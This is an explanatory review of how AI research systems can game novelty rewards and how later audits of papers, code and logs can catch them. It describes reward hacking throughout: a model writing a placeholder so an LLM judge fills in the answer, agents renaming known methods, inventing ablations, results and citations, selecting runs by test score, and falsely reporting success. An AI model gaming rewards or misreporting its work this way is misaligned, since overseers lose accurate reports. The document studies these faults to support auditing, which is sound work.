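# Auditing AI-generated research after the fact as a check on gamed novelty scores

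## What is a novelty reward, and how can an AI system game it?

An AI research system is software, usually built around a large language model (LLM), that proposes an idea, runs experiments and writes a paper about the results. Developers want these systems to make new discoveries, so some score the output for how new it appears. They use this score, called a *novelty reward*, to train the system or to choose among its papers. But a paper can appear new without being new, and training on the score can push a system towards writing such papers. *Gaming*, which machine learning researchers also call reward hacking, means raising the score without delivering what its designers wanted it to measure.

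One proposed check on gaming is to inspect a project's research artifacts after the system has received its reward. A *research artifact* is anything from a project that other people can inspect, mainly the paper, the code, the data and the run logs (the record a program keeps while an experiment runs). Even months later, someone can read the paper, rerun the code or repeat the study. How well this check works depends on what the system was rewarded for and how quickly it received the reward.

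### From an idea to a paper

*The AI Scientist* (2024), an early system of this kind, began by prompting a model to propose an idea and justify how it differed from existing ones. Its successor, presented in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), searches the literature, runs experiments, writes a manuscript and puts it through a simulated peer review. One of its manuscripts scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop, where the bar is lower than at a main conference. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in their survey of the field, *Deep Research*, call such a program a "full-stack AI Scientist" and list novelty and reproducibility among the qualities evaluators look for in its work.

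*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from one existing paper and its code. An LLM lists the paper's limitations and suggests ways around them, then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for similar ideas and refines any suggestion that is too close to one. A coding agent gets 12 rounds to turn the idea into a program that runs, and up to 50 more to beat the original paper's results. The system then runs ablation studies, experiments that remove or vary one part of a method to see what that part contributes. A writing agent drafts the paper, collects comments from AI reviewers and revises. The team tried about ten ideas for each starting paper and ended up with one that worked. Real improvements take many attempts at that rate, which leaves plenty of room for an easier way to get the same score.

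### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a judge or formula gives it a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose four papers receive rewards of 4, 5, 4 and 7. The average is 5, so the fourth paper is 2 points above it, and the update makes similar text more likely. The calculation is the same whether the 7 came from a discovery or a well-chosen title, so the model can learn to game the reward without any plan to deceive.

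*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) contains a novelty reward simple enough to write down. For each idea, a program retrieves n related papers from the internet. It converts the idea and the papers into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and takes the average cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two such lists point the same way):

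S_avg = (1/n) × [cos(idea, paper 1) + … + cos(idea, paper n)]

Each idea gets an innovation score from 0 to 10, which is higher the more the idea differs from those papers. A score above 5 earns a novelty reward of 1, and any other score earns 0. A separate term rewards correct formatting. An idea can therefore earn the novelty reward because it is new, because its wording is odd, or because the search missed the one paper that would have shown it wasn't new.

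Other developers ask an LLM to score novelty. In *NanoResearch* (2026), the LLM judge follows a 1–10 rubric: 1–2 for a near-duplicate of existing work, 5–6 for one clear local change, 7–8 for a substantively different mechanism, and 9–10 for a core idea beyond routine recombination. The rubric includes an instruction to penalise trivial changes, such as tuning a setting. *NanoResearch* uses these scores to report results, but they could also serve as a training reward.

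Developers can also use a score to choose between outputs or systems without training on it. For example, a developer might generate ten ideas and keep the one that a model ranks as most novel, or compare two versions of a system by their average review score. Choosing by score can favour flawed papers. When Miyai and colleagues checked their system's papers by hand, they chose one that an AI reviewer had scored at 6 over two scored at 6.25 and 6.50, because the higher-scoring papers contained more invented numbers and claims.

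Researchers have observed gaming during training. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas, using an LLM judge that gave a reward of 1 if an idea matched the abstract of a real, accepted paper and 0 if it did not. They chose matching over novelty because LLMs detect similarity more reliably than novelty. The model still gamed the judge. Some ideas grew very long, and others became vague enough to fit any abstract. In other cases the model wrote a placeholder, "... the answer part ...", instead of an idea. The judge, which had been given the real abstract, filled in the blank while reasoning, decided that its own idea matched the abstract, and gave a reward of 1.

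The team replaced the single judge with a panel of LLMs that debate each case. On 177 examples labelled by experts, precision (the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward) rose from 0.85 to 1.00. But a fixed set of old examples can't include new tricks that emerge in later training runs. The fix also depended on having a right answer to compare with, which new ideas don't have.

### Why novelty is hard to score

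*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) starts from the principle that a paper is novel only relative to earlier work. *Prior art* is earlier work that already contains the idea or result that an author claims as new, and a single piece of it disproves the claim. Confirming the claim is much harder, because prior art may exist in another field under different terms, and no search covers everything. Novelty also depends on the date, since an idea that was new in January may not be new in June.

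A designer also can't specify the target in advance, because anyone who could describe the next discovery exactly would have made most of it already. A rubric therefore has to use general descriptions such as "a substantively different mechanism". The value of a new idea can take a long time to show, but a training run needs a score the same day. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists took them up in 1900.

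Judges therefore score proxies for novelty. One proxy is reviewer enthusiasm, which mostly measures general quality. Liu and Zhai selected papers from ICLR, a large machine learning conference, that reviewers agreed were very high or very low in novelty. Those labels matched acceptance and rejection for 93.5% of papers on technical novelty and 97% on empirical novelty. One LLM-based scorer, RAG-Novelty, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' technical novelty ratings. When Liu and Zhai swapped each paper's literature summary for that of another paper picked at random, the correlation was still 0.68, which shows that the scorer had been rating the title and abstract without using the earlier work.

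Distance from known papers detects plain copying better. In the same study, Liu and Zhai added an exact copy or a paraphrase of a paper to the comparison pool, and two embedding measures lowered the paper's score in at least 97% of cases. But real prior art rarely looks like a paraphrase. Liu and Zhai also collected 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. When they added the earlier paper to the pool, the measure with the best overall record lowered the score in only a quarter of those cases.

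LLM judges have a different weakness, which is that their verdicts can depend on how the request is worded. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) showed six judges pairs of research ideas and asked which idea was more novel, varying the wording of the request. For one judge, deleting a sentence that mentioned conference reviewers changed the verdict on 55.8% of identical pairs. In each of those cases, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Providing five abstracts of related work improved some judges and not others. A newer model with unlimited web searches cost ten times as much as the best judge given only those abstracts and scored 11 points lower. The judges' errors also favor anyone gaming the score. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports that LLM judges keep finding some aspect of novelty in an idea even when it has none.

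Human experts are an imperfect standard too, because their judgments may reflect personal preference or gaps in their reading. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own benchmark.

### A system that writes 1,000 papers a week

A hypothetical system writes 1,000 machine learning papers a week. An LLM judge scores each paper from 1 to 10 on a rubric like the one in *NanoResearch*, and the score becomes the system's reward the same day. The system can raise its average score in at least two ways without producing any new ideas.

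An AI system can game a novelty reward by renaming a known method. For example, label smoothing is a standard trick for training classifiers that sets the target for the right answer to, say, 0.95 instead of 1, which keeps the model from becoming overconfident. Suppose the system calls this "target diffusion", derives it in the language of physics and cites nothing on label smoothing. An accurate novelty score would be 1 or 2, but a judge that misses the connection might give 7.

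*The novelty exposed* (2026) looked for hidden renaming by human authors in 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found no cases. The makers of the Falcon model, for instance, wrote "multigroup" for grouped-query attention but gave the usual name and the source in the same sentence. This is mildly reassuring about human authors, but the search covered techniques that the reports acknowledged as known, so it would have missed an author who concealed the origin altogether. The finding also may not apply to the imaginary system, which, unlike human authors, has no reputation to lose.

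The other way to game the reward is to overstate a small change. For example, the system adjusts the weight of one term in a training formula, gains 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on one dataset, and claims to give the first principled account of how to balance training objectives. This is a 2 or a 3 on the rubric.

There is decent evidence that LLM judges would reward a paper for claiming to be novel. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, examined 99,245 articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment. Abstracts with phrases such as "the first attempt" got higher ChatGPT scores in all four groups of disciplines. The differences were small, 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 4, and those articles may simply have been more original. Experiments can avoid this problem by changing only the wording.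 In one that Kousha and Thelwall summarise, LLMs rewrote 120 ICLR submissions, and five LLM reviewers scored them. Assertive claims of novelty generally raised the scores and cautious ones lowered them, though the size of the effect varied by reviewer.

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with confident and cautious versions of 504 ICLR papers, and LLM reviewers preferred the confident versions. The cautious versions differed much more from the originals, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words against 1.5, while the confident versions gained only about one emphatic expression per 1,000 words. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from reviewers penalizing hedging rather than rewarding emphasis. Training on such scores would still teach the imaginary system to drop its caveats.

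Made-up data can also raise the score, though neither route requires it. In Miyai and colleagues' system, the writing agent often invented ablation studies after an AI reviewer flagged them as insufficient, and the review score went up. The reviewer saw only the manuscript, so it could not detect the fabrication.

### From the reward to the discovery of a fault

The judge rewards the "target diffusion" paper on the day the system writes it, and the next update to the model's parameters may follow within hours. Any evidence that the paper didn't deserve the reward would only come later.

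The first opportunity to catch the gaming is an *audit*, an inspection of finished research artifacts by someone other than their producer. An audit can begin as soon as the artifacts exist, but it may never happen. An auditor who opens the code will find a few familiar lines that soften the targets, and comparing them with prior art will show that the method is not new.

An audit may include a *reproduction*, which means obtaining the reported results again from the original code and data. A reproduction can also be done separately. It would succeed for these two papers, because label smoothing works as well under its new name as under the old one, and the 0.2 points did appear on that dataset. Reproduction is good at catching invented ablation studies, which have no runs behind them, but it doesn't test novelty.

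A *replication* tests the same claim with new data or an independent implementation. It takes more work than a reproduction, so it tends to come later, perhaps months after the reward. The small gain in accuracy may well disappear when tested this way, and the overstated paper's claim may well fail too. The renamed method would pass again. A paper can therefore pass both reproduction and replication without containing anything new, and only a comparison with prior art would reveal this.

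*Retraction*, a journal or conference's formal withdrawal of a paper it published, is the last step, if it happens at all. Publishers mostly reserve it for serious error and misconduct, which would include invented results but probably not an inflated abstract.

Suppose a judge rewards a paper for presenting label smoothing under a new name, and an auditor recognises the method 13 weeks later. By then the system has written another 13,000 papers. A developer can still revise the old reward, but every training update since has built on it. If renaming earned high rewards in the first week, the later papers probably contain more of it.

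## Why might research be easier to check afterwards than other things an AI does?

The auditor who recognised label smoothing 13 weeks late could do so only because the paper and its code still existed. Had the AI system spent those weeks trading shares or answering customers' emails, an auditor would have had much less to examine and probably much less chance of putting things right. This is the main reason to hope that late checks work better for research than for most other things an AI system does. The argument has five premises:

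1. *Persistence*: research artifacts still exist months or years after the system receives its reward.
2. *Readability*: someone who opens them can follow the work and rerun the code.
3. *Independent checking*: people who didn't produce the work can check it, and they have the time and skill to do so.
4. *Reversibility*: someone can undo the harm that a gamed paper does before the check.
5. *Feedback*: the findings reach whoever sets the reward or decides what to release.

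The argument depends on all five. Perfect records don't help if nobody has time to read them, and an accurate audit changes nothing if the developer never hears of it. Feedback is easy to overlook because human researchers partly supply their own, since someone who fears exposure in five years may be more careful today. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of that fear, so discovering a fault won't discourage the next one unless it affects a reward or a release decision.

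### A paper and a trade

An auditor who has the code and data behind a machine learning paper can recreate the experiment, change one setting and see whether the result still holds. A decision to sell shares is harder to check. If an AI agent sells a large block one morning, a log will record the time and price, but not what would have happened if the agent had waited. Other traders reacted to the sale and nobody can rerun that morning's market, so an auditor may never learn whether selling was a good decision.

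Undoing an action is a separate problem from checking it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly. The earlier state must have been recorded in full, whoever is responsible must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The share sale fails the last two even if the log is complete. A message that the sender deletes fails the last, because the recipient may already have read it. A draft paper on the developer's own server can meet all three. Once the paper is public, outsiders may already have read it too, so it is safer to assume reversibility before publication than after.

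Many of the tools that AI agents use have effects that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools by how far someone could undo the results. They placed 203 outside the mildest class, and 115 of those in the strictest, which includes any tool that delivers content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts and unreliable. When Sufi re-rated 148 of the tools with an AI assistant's help, only 75 ratings stayed the same, and most of the others moved towards "harder to undo".

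Developers can make live actions easier to check afterwards, but they have to build tools to do it. *GoEX* (2024) proposes software that lets an agent act first and humans judge the outcome later. The design needs an undo function and limits on the damage that any action can do. For example, the software might save a local copy of an email before the agent deletes it, but a saved copy doesn't help if the agent has already sent a message.

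Research and action differ in degree. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's internal state, which a developer can always roll back, from its changes to the outside world, which a developer can only sometimes reverse. A research agent that only writes and runs code mostly changes files. One that directs a chemistry laboratory also uses up samples, which makes it more like an agent that trades shares.

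### A second look, years later

Auditors can return to a paper when better tools become available, whereas they usually get only one useful look at a live action. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes an example from quantum information theory, the generalized quantum Stein's lemma. It appeared in 2010 and was widely used until someone found a gap in the proof thirteen years later. Researchers have since put a new proof through Lean, a program that verifies every step and didn't exist in 2010, and this exposed further small imprecisions.

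Gusev and Bernal Neira saw something similar in their own experiment, in which groups of AI agents worked on open-ended research for several weeks. The agents reported certified bounds (limits on the best possible answer, with evidence a program can check) for 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit by an agent found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. Because the agents had kept the records, they could recheck every bound, and 188 passed. The other 81 had invalid justifications, though none was shown to be false. A fresh run then certified 203.

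Repeated audits can also make up for weak ones. The *detection rate*, written d, is the share of gamed papers that an audit flags when it examines them. If n audits miss things independently of one another, the chance that at least one flags a gamed paper is

1 − (1 − d)^n

With a detection rate of 0.3 and independent audits, one audit catches 30% of gamed papers, three catch 66% and five catch 83%. But independence is hard to achieve. Five auditors who search the same database for "target diffusion" will probably all miss earlier work on label smoothing, so the fifth adds almost nothing. A later audit helps most when it uses a different method from the earlier ones.

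### When a late correction is good enough

AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, has a more precise version of the ideas of reversibility and feedback. *Low Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. In such a situation, a system may behave badly for a while when it meets something new, but developers can collect feedback and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. Christiano introduced the idea to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of preventing rare disasters.

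His formal version uses three quantities. T is the number of decisions the system makes, ρ is the most harm that any one of them can do, and k is the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before developers can train on the feedback from an earlier one. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that does what its designers want, below

C × ρ × k × √T

where C is a constant. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks over time.

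The longer audit findings take to reach training, the longer it takes for the bound to become useful. For the system that writes 1,000 papers a week, if each week's batch counts as one decision and C is set to 1 for simplicity, the worst conceivable total after T weeks is ρ × T. The bound is lower than that only once T is greater than k². This happens after 169 weeks, or more than three years, if findings take 13 weeks to reach training, and after 16 weeks if they take four. These figures are only a rough guide, since mathematicians have proved bounds of this type for simpler models than neural networks, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

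The two parts of the five-premise argument that depend on low stakes are reversibility, which keeps ρ small, and feedback, which keeps k short. The other three premises concern whether the correction is right, and Christiano's proof sketch assumes a perfect objective. He acknowledges that nobody can compute one, partly because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody learns until years later. This will often happen with novelty rewards.

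Christiano warns that even when stakes are low, a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans don't understand. A research literature could deteriorate this way if it slowly filled with existing methods under new names, since no single paper would do much harm.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply Christiano's idea to a hypothetical AI research agent. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The agent can influence the world only through what it sends out, and the developers keep training it while they use it. Buhl and colleagues think this plausibly counts as low-stakes, though they don't believe anyone could yet make a strong safety argument from their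 sketch. The stakes depend partly on how the developers set up the agent, because the same agent with an internet connection and permission to publish would be much harder to correct in time.

### Judging the paper or its producer

An auditor can examine a piece of work or look into how it was produced. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. To judge a string theory textbook, for example, an auditor could try to follow the physics, or could ask about the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Most real judgments mix the two. In another of his examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a good story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if Bob were a superintelligence.

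Readers should similarly give much less weight to the confidence of the derivation in the "target diffusion" paper if they know that the system that wrote it is rewarded for appearing novel. Without knowing this, they might take the confidence as a sign that the author knew the field well.

Gusev and Bernal Neira think a result should be judged by whether it is correct, new and useful, and that people can check all three without knowing who or what produced it. This is convincing for a proof that Lean accepts, as long as someone confirms that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. It is less convincing for novelty, because no search can confirm that a result is new, so the auditor has to rely partly on some assumption about the producer.

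Such assumptions are easier to justify for people. Carlsmith notes that an employer's code review may catch innocent mistakes but miss deliberately hidden flaws, and that it can still be good enough if the employer has reason to trust the programmer. He expects evidence of trustworthiness to be harder to get for AI systems. Developers can look for it by studying how a system behaves on tasks they can check fully, or by examining its internal workings.

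Late auditing mostly evaluates a model's outputs, though it can also use run logs, which record some of the process. A large part of its appeal is that an auditor can rerun an experiment without understanding the model that designed it.

### Where the argument could fail

An auditor may understand every sentence of a paper and still be unable to tell whether its conclusion is true, which weakens the argument that research is easier to check because it is readable. Buhl and colleagues discuss *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that would take an impractical amount of computation to find. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, add that future AI research may rest on concepts that humans can't follow at all. An auditor could reject work that is too obscure to check, but the most novel results are likely to be in unfamiliar work, so this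 rule would throw out some of the discoveries the reward was meant to encourage.

Another objection is that the system writes both the result and the evidence for it. Suppose it trains a model 40 times with different random starting points and saves only the logs of the best three. Everything the auditor opens is genuine, and a rerun with the same starting points gives the same numbers. This undermines persistence, because the 37 runs that matter most are missing, and readability, because the remaining files are clear but misleading. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes tamper-evident logs for the whole life of a project. Hiding the other 37 runs would be much harder if software outside the system's control kept those logs. Logs can't do much about a paper that leaves out the usual name of a known method.

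Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a system on human approval makes independent checking harder, because the errors that remain are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. An AI system may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't know to look for them. In one of their examples, an agent tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model. AI auditors could do some of the work that human reviewers don't have time for, but Gusev and Bernal Neira caution that these auditors can share the blind spots of the system they review.

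People may also leave papers unchecked even when they have the capacity to check them. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person coded the papers, and with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be as high as 28%.

Whether a mistake can be undone depends on how people use the research. Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields later work exposes earlier mistakes, as when physicists abandoned the luminiferous aether, the medium they had thought carried light. They worry about research into whether an AI system is safe to deploy, because if the answer is wrong, the developer may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Carlsmith similarly argues that a developer can try again after a failed training run but may not get a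 second chance after a critical flaw in a safety assessment. The five-premise argument is therefore much stronger for a paper on label smoothing than for one that a developer uses to justify a release.

Feedback from an audit may come too late to be useful, since after 13 weeks the developer may have replaced the model that wrote the paper. Faster feedback is risky if developers train the system on what auditors find. This training rewards the system for passing audits, which it can do by writing better papers or by making faults that auditors miss. Audits can then become a less reliable independent check.

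## What traces does gaming leave in the paper, the code and the data?

An auditor can only catch gaming that leaves a trace in the research artifacts. Some traces are visible in the paper, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. But the paper is usually the worst place to look, because the system wrote it to earn the reward. The code, data and run logs are by-products of the work, and a system has to do more to make all of them fit a false claim.

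The table lists the main kinds of gaming. It leaves out copied ideas, because the evidence for those is in other people's papers.

| Kind of gaming | What an inspector could find | Where to look | When the trace is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing favourable benchmarks | Datasets easier than the question calls for; trials on other datasets that the paper omits | Planning notes, logs | The system tried other datasets without logging them |
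| Letting test data leak into training | Overlapping data splits; a step that uses test answers; scores above the possible maximum | Code, data | The model saw the test data before the project began |
| Misusing metrics | A metric that differs from the one in the task; results on other metrics that the paper omits | Task instructions, code, logs | The system never computed the less flattering metric |
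| Reporting the best of many runs | More runs than the paper mentions; a rule that selects by test score | Logs, selection code | The system kept only the winning run |
| Describing a method that the code doesn't implement | Missing steps, unused components, different settings | Paper and code side by side | The released code is not the code that ran |
| Inventing results | Numbers with no run behind them | Logs, results files | The system invented the results file too |
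| Inventing references | No such work, or a real title with the wrong authors | Bibliographic databases | The databases don't cover the field |

### Four faults in one artificial task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for the first four faults in the table. Both systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are probably a poor guide to how often newer systems make these mistakes. The methods are still useful because the team had to find a way to make each fault visible.

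The team invented a task that could not have been in either system's training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule (say, exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place) determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". Because the team wrote the rule and made the data, they knew what a sound result could look like.

For benchmark selection, they built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and asked each system to choose four. The systems could see the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Of 1,000 research ideas from The AI Scientist v2, 350 named their datasets, and 47.1% of those choices came from the easiest of five tiers. When they removed the scores, that fell to 18.0%. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4%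 of the runs where it made a choice. A reader of either system's paper would see four datasets and might find nothing odd about them. To notice the pattern, an auditor needs the list of datasets that the system passed over.

To look for data leakage, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would then match only 80% or 70% of them, so a much higher score means something is wrong. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs, and the team found it had often cut the dataset down or made up a new one. Agent Laboratory did this in two runs, and neither of the resulting papers mentioned it. With real data nobody knows the exact maximum accuracy, so an auditor would have to read the code that loads the dataset.

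The test for metric misuse used two equally reasonable accuracy metrics. One gives extra weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours. The team could make either score lower than the other by mislabelling certain test examples. A system that games its metrics would report the higher score. Agent Laboratory instead followed the order in which its instructions listed the metrics. When the shape metric came first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the team had made that score the lower one. The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs and replaced both with its own in 16.

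Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. An auditor who sees only that a metric is missing can't tell a careless omission from a self-serving one. But if the omission raises the reward, training will reinforce it either way.

The clearest fault was selection by test score. Both systems run several experiments and use an internal scoring step to decide which one to develop or report. The team took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A scoring step that did not use test results would make the same choices as before. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the weakest candidate in 200 trials with the original scores, but chose it in 49% of trials after the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

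Reporting only the best of five runs inflates the result, because the best score is partly due to luck. The reported number still comes from a real run, so the evidence of inflation is in the records of the other four.

### Detection with and without logs

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the logs and code help an auditor. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half of which contained it, and asked an LLM whether the fault was present. They gave the LLM only the paper in one condition and the paper, logs and code in the other.

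| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Detection rate, paper alone | Detection rate with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% |
| Best of many runs | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78% |

With only the paper, the LLM did about as well as a coin toss. Given more than the paper, it improved most at detecting data leakage, which makes sense because that mistake is in the code. Even with full logs, it missed a third of the cases in which a system had reported the best of many runs.

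The *false alarm rate*, f, is the share of sound papers that an audit flags. It fell from 44% to 30% with the extra files, which is still high. If 100 of 1,000 papers were gamed, an audit with this accuracy would flag 78 of them and 270 of the 900 sound papers.

The test was also easier than a real audit in two ways. The instructions told the LLM which fault to look for and what signs to expect. When the systems rarely committed a fault, the team inserted it by hand and edited the logs to record it accurately. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss faults that never appear in the logs.

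Some evidence suggests that newer agents do better. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which researchers reviewed all the code and the raw model calls. The agents began with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results, and they supplied one script that reproduced every result. Subagents misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. However, two case studies can't show how an agent would behave after training on a novelty reward.

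### When the paper and the code disagree

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real mismatches between papers and their code, mostly in AI research. The mismatches come from public complaints on GitHub and from reports by people who had tried to reproduce a paper. In some cases the code does something different from what the paper describes. In others it includes an important step that the paper omits, or lacks a step that the paper describes.

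One of the papers describes a network layer that multiplies its input by one learned quantity and adds another. The code first maps both quantities to values between 0 and 1, which makes it a different method. Such code can run without errors and produce the reported score, so reproducing the result wouldn't reveal the mismatch. The cause may be innocent, for instance if one person wrote the code and another wrote the paper. Mismatches are also hard to spot, and the best of 22 language models found only 46.7% of the real ones.

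Auditors can find some mismatches by reading the code and others only by running it, and the audit procedure in *Beyond the Text* (2026) separates the two. Reading the code may show that it generates artificial data where the paper names a real dataset, or that it fixes a setting at an arbitrary value. Running it may show that it crashes or scores far below what the paper claims.

Other traces are easy to misread. In their risk report on Jr. AI Scientist, Miyai and colleagues describe a paper whose method section included a processing step that existed in the code only as an option the experiments never used. An auditor who searched the code for the step would find it and might assume the experiments had used it. The mistake shows up only in the settings of the run that produced the result.

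The same report describes a false improvement that survives a rerun. The system was working on a method for telling images of known classes from images of anything else. Evaluation programs in this field conventionally process images in batches that contain either only known classes or only unknown ones. The coding agent added a step that adjusted each score using statistics from its batch. Because all the images in a batch had the same correct answer, those statistics revealed information about that answer. The accuracy went up, and anyone who reran the code would get the same increase. Miyai and colleagues say a human expert would recognise the error immediately, but someone new to the field could mistake the step for routine normalisation.

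### Claim drift

Comparing a paper with its code checks only part of the path from idea to conclusion. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *claim drift* for an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a system presents as supported and the sources, code or experiments behind it. The cited literature may not support the idea, the code may implement a different design, or the experiment may not justify the conclusion. Suppose a system proposes an add-on to an existing model, but its coding agent replaces the whole model. The claim has drifted if the final report credits the score to the add-on, but not if the system updates its description and conclusion to match the change.

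Wang and colleagues built a research system called XCIENTIST that saves source passages, design changes and test results as it works. They then audited its past projects and those of three other systems, including The AI Scientist v2. The projects covered memory for AI agents, traffic forecasting and neural networks for physics equations. An LLM extracted the main claims and compared each with the saved records. The audit's claim drift rate is

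(confirmed mismatches + unverifiable claims) / claims checked

XCIENTIST's mismatch rate ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, depending on the project and the type of mismatch. The other systems' rates ranged from 10% to 100%.

This rate mostly measures missing records. The published counts add up to 3 confirmed mismatches and 26 unverifiable claims in 362 checks on XCIENTIST. The other three systems had 14 confirmed mismatches and 172 unverifiable claims in 344 checks, so half of their checks were inconclusive.

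Missing records sometimes hide real faults. Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, search more widely for evidence on the claims the first audit could not verify. It found support for 22 of XCIENTIST's 26 such claims and a mismatch in one. For the three other systems, it found support for 113 of 172 and mismatches in 34, and left 25 unresolved. Treating every gap as proof of gaming would therefore be wrong most of the time, but the wider search still found more mismatches than the first audit had confirmed, and an auditor who ignored gaps would miss them.

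Wang and colleagues were auditing their own system, XCIENTIST, among others, and they judged each system's claims using whatever records that system had kept. Human reviewers examined 20 of the judgments and kept 14. Of the other six, five changed from unverifiable to supported after the reviewers recovered more records, and one changed from a confirmed mismatch to supported. The audit is decent evidence that good records make research easier to check, but much weaker evidence that XCIENTIST makes fewer false claims.

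### Invented results

An invented result should be easy to catch when the logs are complete, because no run produced it. Some systems seem to invent results much more than others. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares three coding agents and reports that the worst, Kimi Code, had a 77% rate of mismatches between papers and artifacts. Kimi Code sometimes gave results for comparison methods it had never run. Another agent, Codex, often presented its work as a pilot study, which reduced fabrication but left its papers with less evidence. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

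An agent's progress report is therefore poor evidence that an experiment took place. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) mentions an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but verification confirmed none of them.

Miyai and colleagues found that several of their system's papers described extra experiments that never happened, even though the writing agent had instructions not to include any. These claims were in the ablation and analysis sections, where even careful reviewers might miss them. Giving the agent a well-organised summary of the real results helped more than telling it not to invent data. An auditor with limited time might do well to start with the minor claims, since everybody checks the main results.

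### Invented references

Unlike most other traces, references can be checked against records outside the project, which the system can't alter. The papers that Miyai and colleagues reviewed cited only real works, but often in irrelevant places. The writing agent had read only the abstracts of the papers it added. Earlier in development, it had sometimes invented references, so the team made it retrieve each new one from Semantic Scholar.

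*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tests whether training encourages models to invent citations. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, fixing its predictions and analysis plan before any model answered a question. The study used 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine. One third concerned well-known works, one third concerned obscure but real ones, and one third had no correct citation. Twelve open-weight models answered every question under four prompts. The models came from three families, each with a *base* model, which has had only its initial training on text, and three versions from later stages of training.

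Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7% in models with further training. A prompt for a longer answer that didn't mention citations produced about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. In base models, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, but these models rarely cite anything. When Naboulsi later added three more models, the increase in models with further training persisted, but one added base model fabricated more when asked for citations, so the fall in base models may not be general.

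Fabrication rose sharply with further training, but no more steeply for obscure works than for well-known ones. This contradicted Naboulsi's main prediction about training stages, that the rise would be steepest for obscure works, where a model is unlikely to remember the right answer but a false one looks convincing.

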